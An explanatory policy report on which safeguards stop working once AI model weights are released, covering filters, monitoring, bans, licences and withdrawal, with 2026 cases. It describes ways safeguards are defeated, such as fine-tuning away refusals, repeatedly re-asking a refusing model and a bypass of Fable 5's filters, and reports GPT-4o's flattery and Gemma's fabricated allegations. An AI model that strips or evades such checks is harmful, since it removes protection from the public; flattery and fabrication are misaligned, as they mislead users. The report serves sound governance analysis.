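# Safeguards that cannot be implemented once model weights are openly released

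## Open weights and the kinds of safeguard

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have released open-weight models, as have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The strongest models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are hosted models, also called closed-weight or proprietary models, which users can reach only through servers run by the developer or a provider under contract to it.

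Companies that build advanced models publish policies on how they will prevent serious harm. Many of the safeguards they promise work only while the company runs the model. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent runs on the company's servers, so requests to a copy on someone else's computer never pass through it.

### Weights and how training sets them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights define the model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Weights are stored in ordinary files. At a common precision each weight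 takes two bytes, so the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard disk. The model's knowledge of chemistry and its habit of declining certain questions are both somewhere in the same arrays of numbers, with no labels to tell them apart.

Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the model slightly better at predicting the next token. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in this stage, according to evidence reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and that knowledge is hard to remove. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations,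 ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. This stage includes refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge behind the answers. A developer can post-train the same base model more than once. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3.

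Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which can change its behaviour. It is technically similar to post-training, but anyone with the weights and some computing power can do it, continuing from where the developer stopped. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning needs little data and computation compared with the original training. Techniques such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, reduce the computation further.

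### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, which send users its answers but not its weights. Because every request passes through these servers, the provider can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, check customers' identities and block an account at any time. It can also replace the model with a different version without telling anyone, which is one reason some users prefer their own copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three benefits of open-weight models: they don't change unexpectedly, they send no data back to the developer, and they make certain kinds of safety research possible.

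Users can run a downloaded model on their own hardware or on rented machines. Large models are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 the graphics processors alone for running DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000. Renting hardware costs less, and developers also publish small models trained to imitate larger ones; an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Cost limits who can use the biggest open-weight models, but it gives the developer no control over those who can pay. A cloud company could in principle act against a customer who misuses a rented machine, but it is separate from the developer and has made none of the developer's promises.

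A model can be hosted-only at first and open-weight later. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on its servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. In between, it was an ordinary hosted model, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, listed it as proprietary. A developer that still hosts its model after publishing the weights can keep filtering requests and banning accounts on its own service, but a banned customer can run the model elsewhere.

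### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call such models open source, which overstates how open most of them are. In the scientific sense, open source means that others can inspect the code, data and methods and reproduce the result, but most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full training code. Openness varies considerably between models, and none received full marks when Artificial Analysis (2025) scored them on an openness index covering access and licensing.

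Anyone can try to remove a model's refusals with the weights alone. Withholding the other components, such as the training data, instead hinders outside researchers who want to check what the developer left out of that data.

Some open-weight licences forbid particular uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

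### Where safeguards act

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting serious harm; company policies often call this a mitigation. Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards by stage in a model's life, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Grouping safeguards by where they act is more useful for seeing how an open-weight release affects them. They can act around the running model, inside the weights, in the training data, in the decision to release, or in the outside world.

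Deployment-side safeguards, such as filters that scan questions and answers, usage monitoring, identity checks and account bans, operate outside the model while it runs. These safeguards, and the ability to correct or withdraw a model, depend on control over access, so a developer loses them for every copy it does not host. The developer can publish its filters with the weights, which may help businesses that want them, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

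Refusal training and unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge the model already has, both work by changing the weights. These safeguards are therefore present in every copy of the model, but anyone with a copy can try to train them away. They vary in tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo them by modifying the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. Sometimes a safeguard can be bypassed without modifying the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

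Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who fine-tunes a model with refusal training brings out knowledge the model already has, but an attacker facing a well-filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering is therefore more promising as a safeguard that could survive release, although results so far are mixed, and it is unclear how well it can work in fields such as computer security, where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily.

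Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test the model, give access to a limited group first, or keep the weights private permanently. Testing the model as it stands is not enough, because outsiders will be able to modify it once the weights are open. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains its own model towards harmful ability to estimate what an attacker could obtain. Withholding the weights is a strong safeguard because unpublished weights need no tamper resistance, but the developer loses this option once it publishes them.

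Some defences lie outside the model and work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, so that a person with good instructions still lacks the material. Software makers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. These defences remain in place after an open-weight release, but the release may increase the load on them, and a developer that relies on them depends on other people to run them.

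### Safety frameworks, thresholds and marginal risk

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, when METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a safety framework, including Meta, which later developed Muse Spark Open.

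The framework centres on risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability or risk at which it requires specified measures. Developers usually begin with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe, and ask what capabilities the AI would need to make that path possible. They then test for those capabilities, trying to draw out all that the model can do. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. One criterion for the "Critical" threshold is helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, whatever its plans for release.

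Crossing a threshold thus triggers two main sets of measures, one against theft of the weights and one against misuse of the model. Eleven of the twelve frameworks included the former and all twelve the latter. These measures suit hosted models well but open-weight releases badly, because the developer gives away what the security measures protect, and many of the usual measures against misuse sit outside the weights, in the system that runs the model. Once a model crosses a threshold, a developer that still wants to publish it has to rely on safeguards inside the weights or in the training data, or argue that the release would change little.

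That last argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds little risk if a freely downloadable model already explains it equally well, but a great deal if no other source does.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and the corresponding threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Another company's release does not affect marginal risk measured against fixed baselines like these. If the baseline includes whatever anyone can download today, each open-weight release lowers the marginal risk of the next model of similar ability, and a series of releases can add up to a large change even though no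 single release looks large.

### The gap between open-weight and hosted models in late 2026

How much an open-weight release adds depends partly on how close it comes to the best hosted models, and in late 2026 it can come close. One snapshot of the gap uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is an item response theory estimate of general capability, according to the company's *AI Trends*. Item response theory, also used for school tests, estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale.

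Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best publicly available hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A hosted model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. These lags count from the public launch of the hosted models, and the laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier.

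Other measurements show a similar lag. The research group Epoch AI found, using its own index, that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It had estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been shrinking steadily.

Open-weight models seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking, where much of the present concern lies. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, got as far in this attack as a leading Anthropic model less than seven months older. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Anthropic model. The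 simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treated them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. The two tests differ too much to show whether the gap widened between July and October.

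Open-weight models are still considerably capable despite a lag of some months. Developers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report, which it dates to 29 October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

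## Safeguards that run on the developer's servers

The provider of a hosted model can read the traffic, controls the software that processes it, and knows something about its users. Each deployment-side safeguard depends on at least one of these advantages, and the provider has none of them when other people run their own copies.

### Filters and monitoring

Input and output classifiers are models, usually small, that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. An input classifier scores a request before it reaches the main model. An output classifier scores the answer, often while the main model is still producing it, so that the system can stop the answer partway. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a classifier that Nvidia fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights. The operator can add a written policy for its own service, and the classifier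 returns a verdict and, if asked, a list of the categories violated.

These filters add protection because they are separate from the main model. A cleverly worded prompt that gets the main model to answer must also get past a second model, which users of a hosted service cannot inspect. To run the filters, the provider needs to see the text and control the server, but it doesn't need to know who the user is.

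Usage monitoring covers many requests over time, usually after the model has answered. It can catch what a filter misses, such as someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions over several weeks. To connect those questions, the provider has to keep records and link them to an account.

Once others run the model, developers have only indirect ways to learn about misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, suggests studying abuse of comparable hosted models, examining modified copies that people publish, and sharing warnings across the industry. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse but miss most individual cases. For image models, a watermark may help investigators afterwards. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual images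 made without consent or depicting children, gives the example of police using the watermark in an image on a seized device to identify the model that produced it. But users who run the model themselves can remove a watermark by fine-tuning or editing the weights.

### Controls on who may use the model

An account ban cuts off a user who breaks the rules. To enforce it, the developer must control access and be able to recognise the person, who may otherwise quickly open a new account. After an open-weight release, a ban applies only to the developer's own service.

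Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", make bans harder to evade by tying an account to a real person or company. Such checks are easier for companies that rent out computers for training, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run. Those companies have a few large, identifiable customers, whereas a hosted model receives a great number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. The nearest equivalent for open-weight models is a download form. Developers often ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy, which gives them a record of who obtained the model but no control over how it is used.

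Rate limits cap how much one account can use the model in a given period. They slow misuse that depends on volume, such as mass phishing, and give monitoring time to detect it. People can get around them by spreading requests over many false accounts, so the limits depend on the developer knowing who is behind each account. Someone running a downloaded copy is limited only by their hardware.

Regional blocking excludes users from particular countries. The provider can check a user's internet address, payment card or company registration, though users can disguise the address fairly easily. None of these checks applies to openly released weights, which people can copy from one country to another.

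Trusted access gives vetted users more access than the public. A provider can relax its hacking filters for a vetted security firm and leave them in place for everyone else, or it can limit an entire model to a chosen group. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences. Z.ai similarly had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. Once the weights were public, vetted and unvetted users had the same access, although defenders kept any fixes they had already made.

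Thinking Machines also sells an intermediate option, Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers can do more harm with it than with a service that only answers questions, but the company can still monitor them, keep its guardrails and revoke access.

| Safeguard | Function on a hosted model | What the provider needs | What remains on a copy someone else runs |
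|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Sight of the text, control of the server | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy installs a filter |
| Usage monitoring | Finds patterns across many requests | Stored traffic linked to accounts | Indirect signs, such as download counts and published modified copies |
| Account bans | Cut off a user who breaks the rules | Control of access, a way to recognise the user | A ban from the developer's own service only |
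| Identity checks | Tie accounts to real people or companies | Knowledge of the user | At most a form at download |
| Rate limits | Cap each account's use | Control of the server, a way to spot duplicate accounts | The limits of the user's hardware |
| Regional blocking | Excludes users in some countries | Knowledge of the user's location, control of access | Nothing |
| Trusted access | Gives vetted users more than the public | Knowledge of the user, separate settings for each account | The head start that vetted users had before release |

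The technology for such controls largely exists. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. They apply to major commercial providers that cooperate. Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and treated models on private hardware as a gap in coverage.

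### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone wants a hosted model's help making a nerve agent. The provider may refuse to open an account because of the person's location or a failed identity check. If the person gets an account, the server checks each request against its bans and rate limits, and the input classifier scores the text. The model may still refuse a request that passes. If the model starts to answer, the output classifier can stop it before the dangerous part reaches the screen.

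Even if the other safeguards fail, the exchange remains in the provider's logs. Monitoring may flag it hours later, and the provider can then close the account, alert the police and adjust its filters so that the same wording fails for other users. People get past individual safeguards on hosted models, but they have to beat several of them, and each failed attempt may alert the provider.

The same person could download an open-weight model instead. The download page may ask for a name and agreement to some terms, but the person can give a false name. The weights are then on a disk that the person controls. A program on the same machine converts the request into tokens, runs the calculation with the weights and displays the answer. The person has no account that could be suspended, and the text never passes through anyone else's server.

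Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that still applies. The person can try to remove it by fine-tuning and can test the result as often as they like without alerting anyone. They may not need to do this themselves, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. The person still has to obtain the chemicals, so controls on suppliers apply whether or not the model's weights are open.

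### Companies that host open models for others

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They send requests to a company that hosts the model and pay for each token. One reason is that the developer may not have enough computing power to meet demand. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing power, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve the model too. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published them, the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to competing hosts.

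These hosts can see the traffic, control the server and know something about their customers, so they could run every safeguard in the table. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, already prohibits its customers from using the models to build competing ones. A host's filter can work even on a model without refusals, because the filter is a separate program. Ansari found that controls on the surrounding platform can persist after fine-tuning removes those inside the model.

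Developers can try to influence hosts through the licence. Moonshot AI requires any company that sells access to K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026), almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed this figure. Moonshot could therefore make filtering and customer checks a condition of those agreements. The published licence requires neither, and its revenue threshold is unrelated to how dangerous a particular use is.

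Safeguards are still much weaker with third-party hosting than with a single provider. Someone looking for help with an attack can pick the least careful host. Each host sees only its own traffic, so a customer banned by one can switch to another unless the companies share information. The K3 licence also exempts internal use, meaning any use that does not make the model or its outputs available to outsiders.

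Customers can also avoid a host's filters by renting bare machines. They install the model and choose the software themselves, and the cloud company does not routinely see their prompts. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies verify customers, keep records and enforce rules, but also cites the objection that efficient open-weight models can run in too many places for a few large cloud companies to control. The essay *Responsibility follows control* (2026) points out that open weights can separate roles that a hosted provider combines. One organisation may train a model, another distribute it, a third fine-tune it and a fourth build the product.

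### Guard models published with the weights

Developers can publish a classifier, usually called a guard model, alongside the main model. The accompanying software sends each request to the guard model first and passes it on only if the guard model classifies it as acceptable. The main model works just as well if a user deletes that step.

Meta took this approach with Llama, whose users had to install the company's "safety layer" separately, as Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* (2024) pointed out. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time in some tests, and wrote that they expected guardrails to be part of every deployment. It is reasonable to expect a bank to add guardrails to its customer-service chatbot, but not to expect a criminal to add them.

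Guard models are useful to people who want them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says they reduce accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and give product developers something to build on. Guard models as small as Nvidia's also take little compute to run. However, attackers can study a published guard model for as long as they like, which may help them against a hosted service that uses the same one.

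Researchers are also looking for ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Tse and colleagues describe proposals to encrypt the weights and keep the keys inside the graphics processors, so that a model runs, or accepts changes, only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of the largest models. Users would also lose some of the benefits of open weights, since they would again need someone's permission to run or modify the model.

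### Models too large to run at home

The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately because of their size. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, about twelve times the memory of a laptop with 128 gigabytes. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among actors who can afford the necessary computers and have the expertise to run and fine-tune the models.

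The restriction is looser than the file size suggests. Willison describes a 128-gigabyte laptop running Kimi K2.5, an earlier and smaller model, at about 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes around ten minutes, which is too slow for an automated attack but bearable for someone with a few questions. Many large models also use only part of their weights for each token. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion at a time, which greatly reduces the computation it needs, although the machine still has to store all the weights.

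Most hosts on OpenRouter charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at release, or 1.5 cents for a 1,000-token answer. Paying a host is far cheaper than buying suitable hardware. Ordinary users are therefore more likely to use hosts for large models, which makes the hosts' own safeguards more important.

A model's size does less to stop a capable group. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for less skilled people to use. Those people would still need a powerful machine to run a model the size of K3, or a host willing to serve the altered version, but smaller models don't have this obstacle. Compression keeps moving abilities that once needed a data centre onto consumer hardware, as Ansari notes, so size may only delay private use.

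### Licences and acceptable-use policies

A licence permits people to use a model on certain conditions, and some developers add an acceptable-use policy that lists prohibited purposes. These terms vary a good deal among recent large models. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law but does not list prohibited uses. It does set detailed rules for companies above certain sizes, including when they must display the name "Kimi K3". Thinking Machines published Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the model for.

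Policies probably do influence established companies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) predicts that private businesses will comply because a breach exposes them to legal risk. It also explains that a developer might struggle in court, because these licences rest on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If the person who downloaded a model passes it on, they may have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and the developer may be unable to sue that user directly. The developer also has to discover the violation first, and may then have to pursue it in another country.

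There is little record of enforcement against harmful use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known lawsuit by a model creator over its responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse, though it expected lawsuits to follow. Transformer asked Meta in 2024 how it enforced the Llama terms, received no reply and found no public case of enforcement.

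A more recent episode, from March 2026, concerned business terms. The coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot said this was an authorised partnership. A company of Cursor's size, which sells its product openly, has reason to settle terms with the developer, while someone who uses a model for fraud does not.

Repositories can remove models without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) documents that Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Removal makes a model harder to find but does not affect copies that people already have.

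Restrictions also tend to disappear from view as people modify models and publish new versions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, analysed 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories collected in October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants over up to ten generations of modification. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations, so roughly one in five still did after three. After one generation, only 38% of descendants had enough public information to determine which terms applied, and after seven, only 9% did.

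These results concern what people disclose. A restriction may still be legally binding when nobody repeats it, but later users may never learn of it. Xu and colleagues also simulated possible remedies. Automatically passing on the parent model's licence helped little unless enforcement was nearly complete, because the original model in many families has no stated licence to pass on. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked better, even with only moderate enforcement.

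*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding steps before download, such as explicit consent and safety notices. It also proposes letting users report misuse and having repositories delist models repeatedly linked to it. It argues that written policies can also shape community norms, even where a lawsuit is impractical. Most of these measures operate through public repositories, so they have little effect on copies shared privately.

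## Withdrawing or correcting a released model

Filters and account bans deal with particular requests and users, but sometimes a developer discovers after release that the model itself is at fault and wants to correct or withdraw it. The developer of a hosted model can do this in hours or days. After an open-weight release, the developer can correct or withdraw the model only on its own service.

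### Switching off, rolling back, patching and narrowing

A developer can withdraw or correct a hosted model in four ways. It can switch the model off, roll it back to an earlier version, limit access to some customers, or patch it by retraining the weights or changing something around them, such as a classifier or the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation). Users don't have to install anything or agree to the change.

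In April 2025, OpenAI patched and then rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a few days. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway.

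In June 2026 Anthropic switched a model off, patched it and reopened it in stages within three weeks. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

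Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to Amazon researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompt made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

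Anthropic disagreed with the order. Every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and the company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass. It was still able to comply within about a day, so one letter to one company was enough to take the model out of use everywhere.

### Copies already downloaded

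If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. Anthropic could still have closed its own service and deleted the download page, but downloaded copies would have kept working.

A rollback would have depended on each user choosing to go back to an earlier version. Open weights also let users keep an older version when the newer one is more restrictive. The new classifier would have protected only people who used Anthropic's servers or installed it themselves. Anthropic could also have published corrected weights, and careful businesses would probably have switched to them, though any that had fine-tuned the original would have had to repeat that work. Someone who wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept the old file. Anthropic could not have excluded foreign nationals once copies were abroad.

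In *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the release of weights, like that of other digital data, "cannot feasibly be reversed". Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". A model can also become more dangerous after release without anyone changing the file, because people may find new ways to draw out its capabilities.

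Removal is difficult even when users are willing to cooperate, because the developer may not know who they are. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Its foreword compares this to the use of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. The committee is worried about dependence on China rather than a flaw in one model, and replacing a model may be much easier than replacing equipment on a radio mast. But someone first has to find where the model is running, which is also a problem for a developer that wants to warn its users about a flaw.

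### Open models that developers tried to pull back

Microsoft tried to withdraw an entire open model in April 2024. Its researchers had published WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral AI's open model Mixtral 8x22B, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The developers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before a release, Android Authority reported. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

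At least one cloud company, OctoAI, had also started serving the model. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* reports that Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 almost as fast as OctoAI could put it online. OctoAI listed it under the generic name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone looking for remaining copies by name could have missed it. The developers withdrew WizardLM-2 because they had skipped a test, and nobody had reported a dangerous flaw in it. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly copies spread but weak evidence of the harm they do.

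Microsoft had a more serious reason to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS, an open model it released on 25 August 2025. The model generates up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers and can clone a voice from a recording. In a notice dated 5 September in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft said it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code.

Volunteers made a backup the day before the notice, after Microsoft had taken down the original pages. Their project, vibevoice-community (2025), later added fine-tuning tools, which people can use to adapt the model to a new voice. The volunteers did not need Microsoft's permission because it had released the code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it.

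Copies of the larger VibeVoice model were still online a year later. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page credited another user's re-upload as the source of its copy. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* offered a version converted for a widely used software library. The re-uploaded page still listed Microsoft's precautions against misuse, including logging requests to detect patterns of abuse, which Microsoft cannot do when the model runs on someone else's machine.

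Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial, as its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still included the smaller 1.5B speech model in July 2026. The company released a different version in December 2025 that cannot clone voices, according to the volunteers' documentation, but anyone who wants voice cloning can use the older models.

Google took a much smaller step in November 2025, when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a site where developers try out models. Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its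 way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted, and the weights stayed public.

Google had therefore restricted one means of access to the model and had not tried to recall it. In a second letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn complained that developers had already put the weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She gave a figure of more than 200 million downloads. She added that Gemini, Google's hosted model, did not make up allegations when asked the same question. Google could have removed the weights from public download pages or published a corrected Gemma. Either step might have meant fewer new users of the faulty version, but it would not have changed the copies in those applications.

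### What the option to withdraw is worth

The ability to withdraw a model has value even before anyone knows whether withdrawal will be needed. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to estimate that value.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a serious flaw is discovered soon after release and then causes 10 units of harm for each month the model stays in use. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it after one month, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 units. If the weights are open, copies stay in use for 24 months, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 units. In this example, the option to withdraw is worth 11.5 units, so publishing the weights is worthwhile only if it brings more than that in benefits beyond those of a hosted version.

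The benefits of open weights can be substantial. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to an open model to defend itself after a leading commercial model refused to help. Withdrawal also has drawbacks for users. Fable 5's customers lost access for more than two weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, and nobody could have cut off users who had their own copies.

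If a better model replaces the flawed one and everyone moves to it after six months, the expected loss from open copies falls to 3 units and the option to withdraw is worth only 2.5. However, the benefits of having published the old model also end after six months. To make up for the lost option, openness has to provide about 0.42 units of extra benefit a month over six months, compared with about 0.48 over 24 months. A short life therefore greatly reduces the expected harm from a bad release but only slightly strengthens the case for releasing.

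People may also move to newer models at different speeds. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so many users adopt new models quickly. Quick adoption helps most with flaws that nobody wants, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Someone who deliberately exploits a flaw has reason to keep the old model until a newer one works equally well for their purpose. After that, the harm continues, but the old release adds little to it.

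The example also assumes that the developer notices the flaw and acts on it. If the chance of this were only 50%, the expected loss from the hosted model would rise to 6.25 units, and the option would be worth 5.75. Companies lose revenue when they withdraw a model, so they may be reluctant to do so. And if an attacker could do all the damage in the first month, withdrawing the model at the end of that month would save nothing.

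### Ordering platforms and cloud companies to remove a model

Governments might partly recover the ability to withdraw a dangerous model by ordering other companies to remove it. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that mandatory safety reviews would have little force unless the government could ban models that fail them. He thinks such a ban is enforceable because people would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these companies. He expects banned models to circulate underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use them. He compares the ban to gun and copyright laws, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

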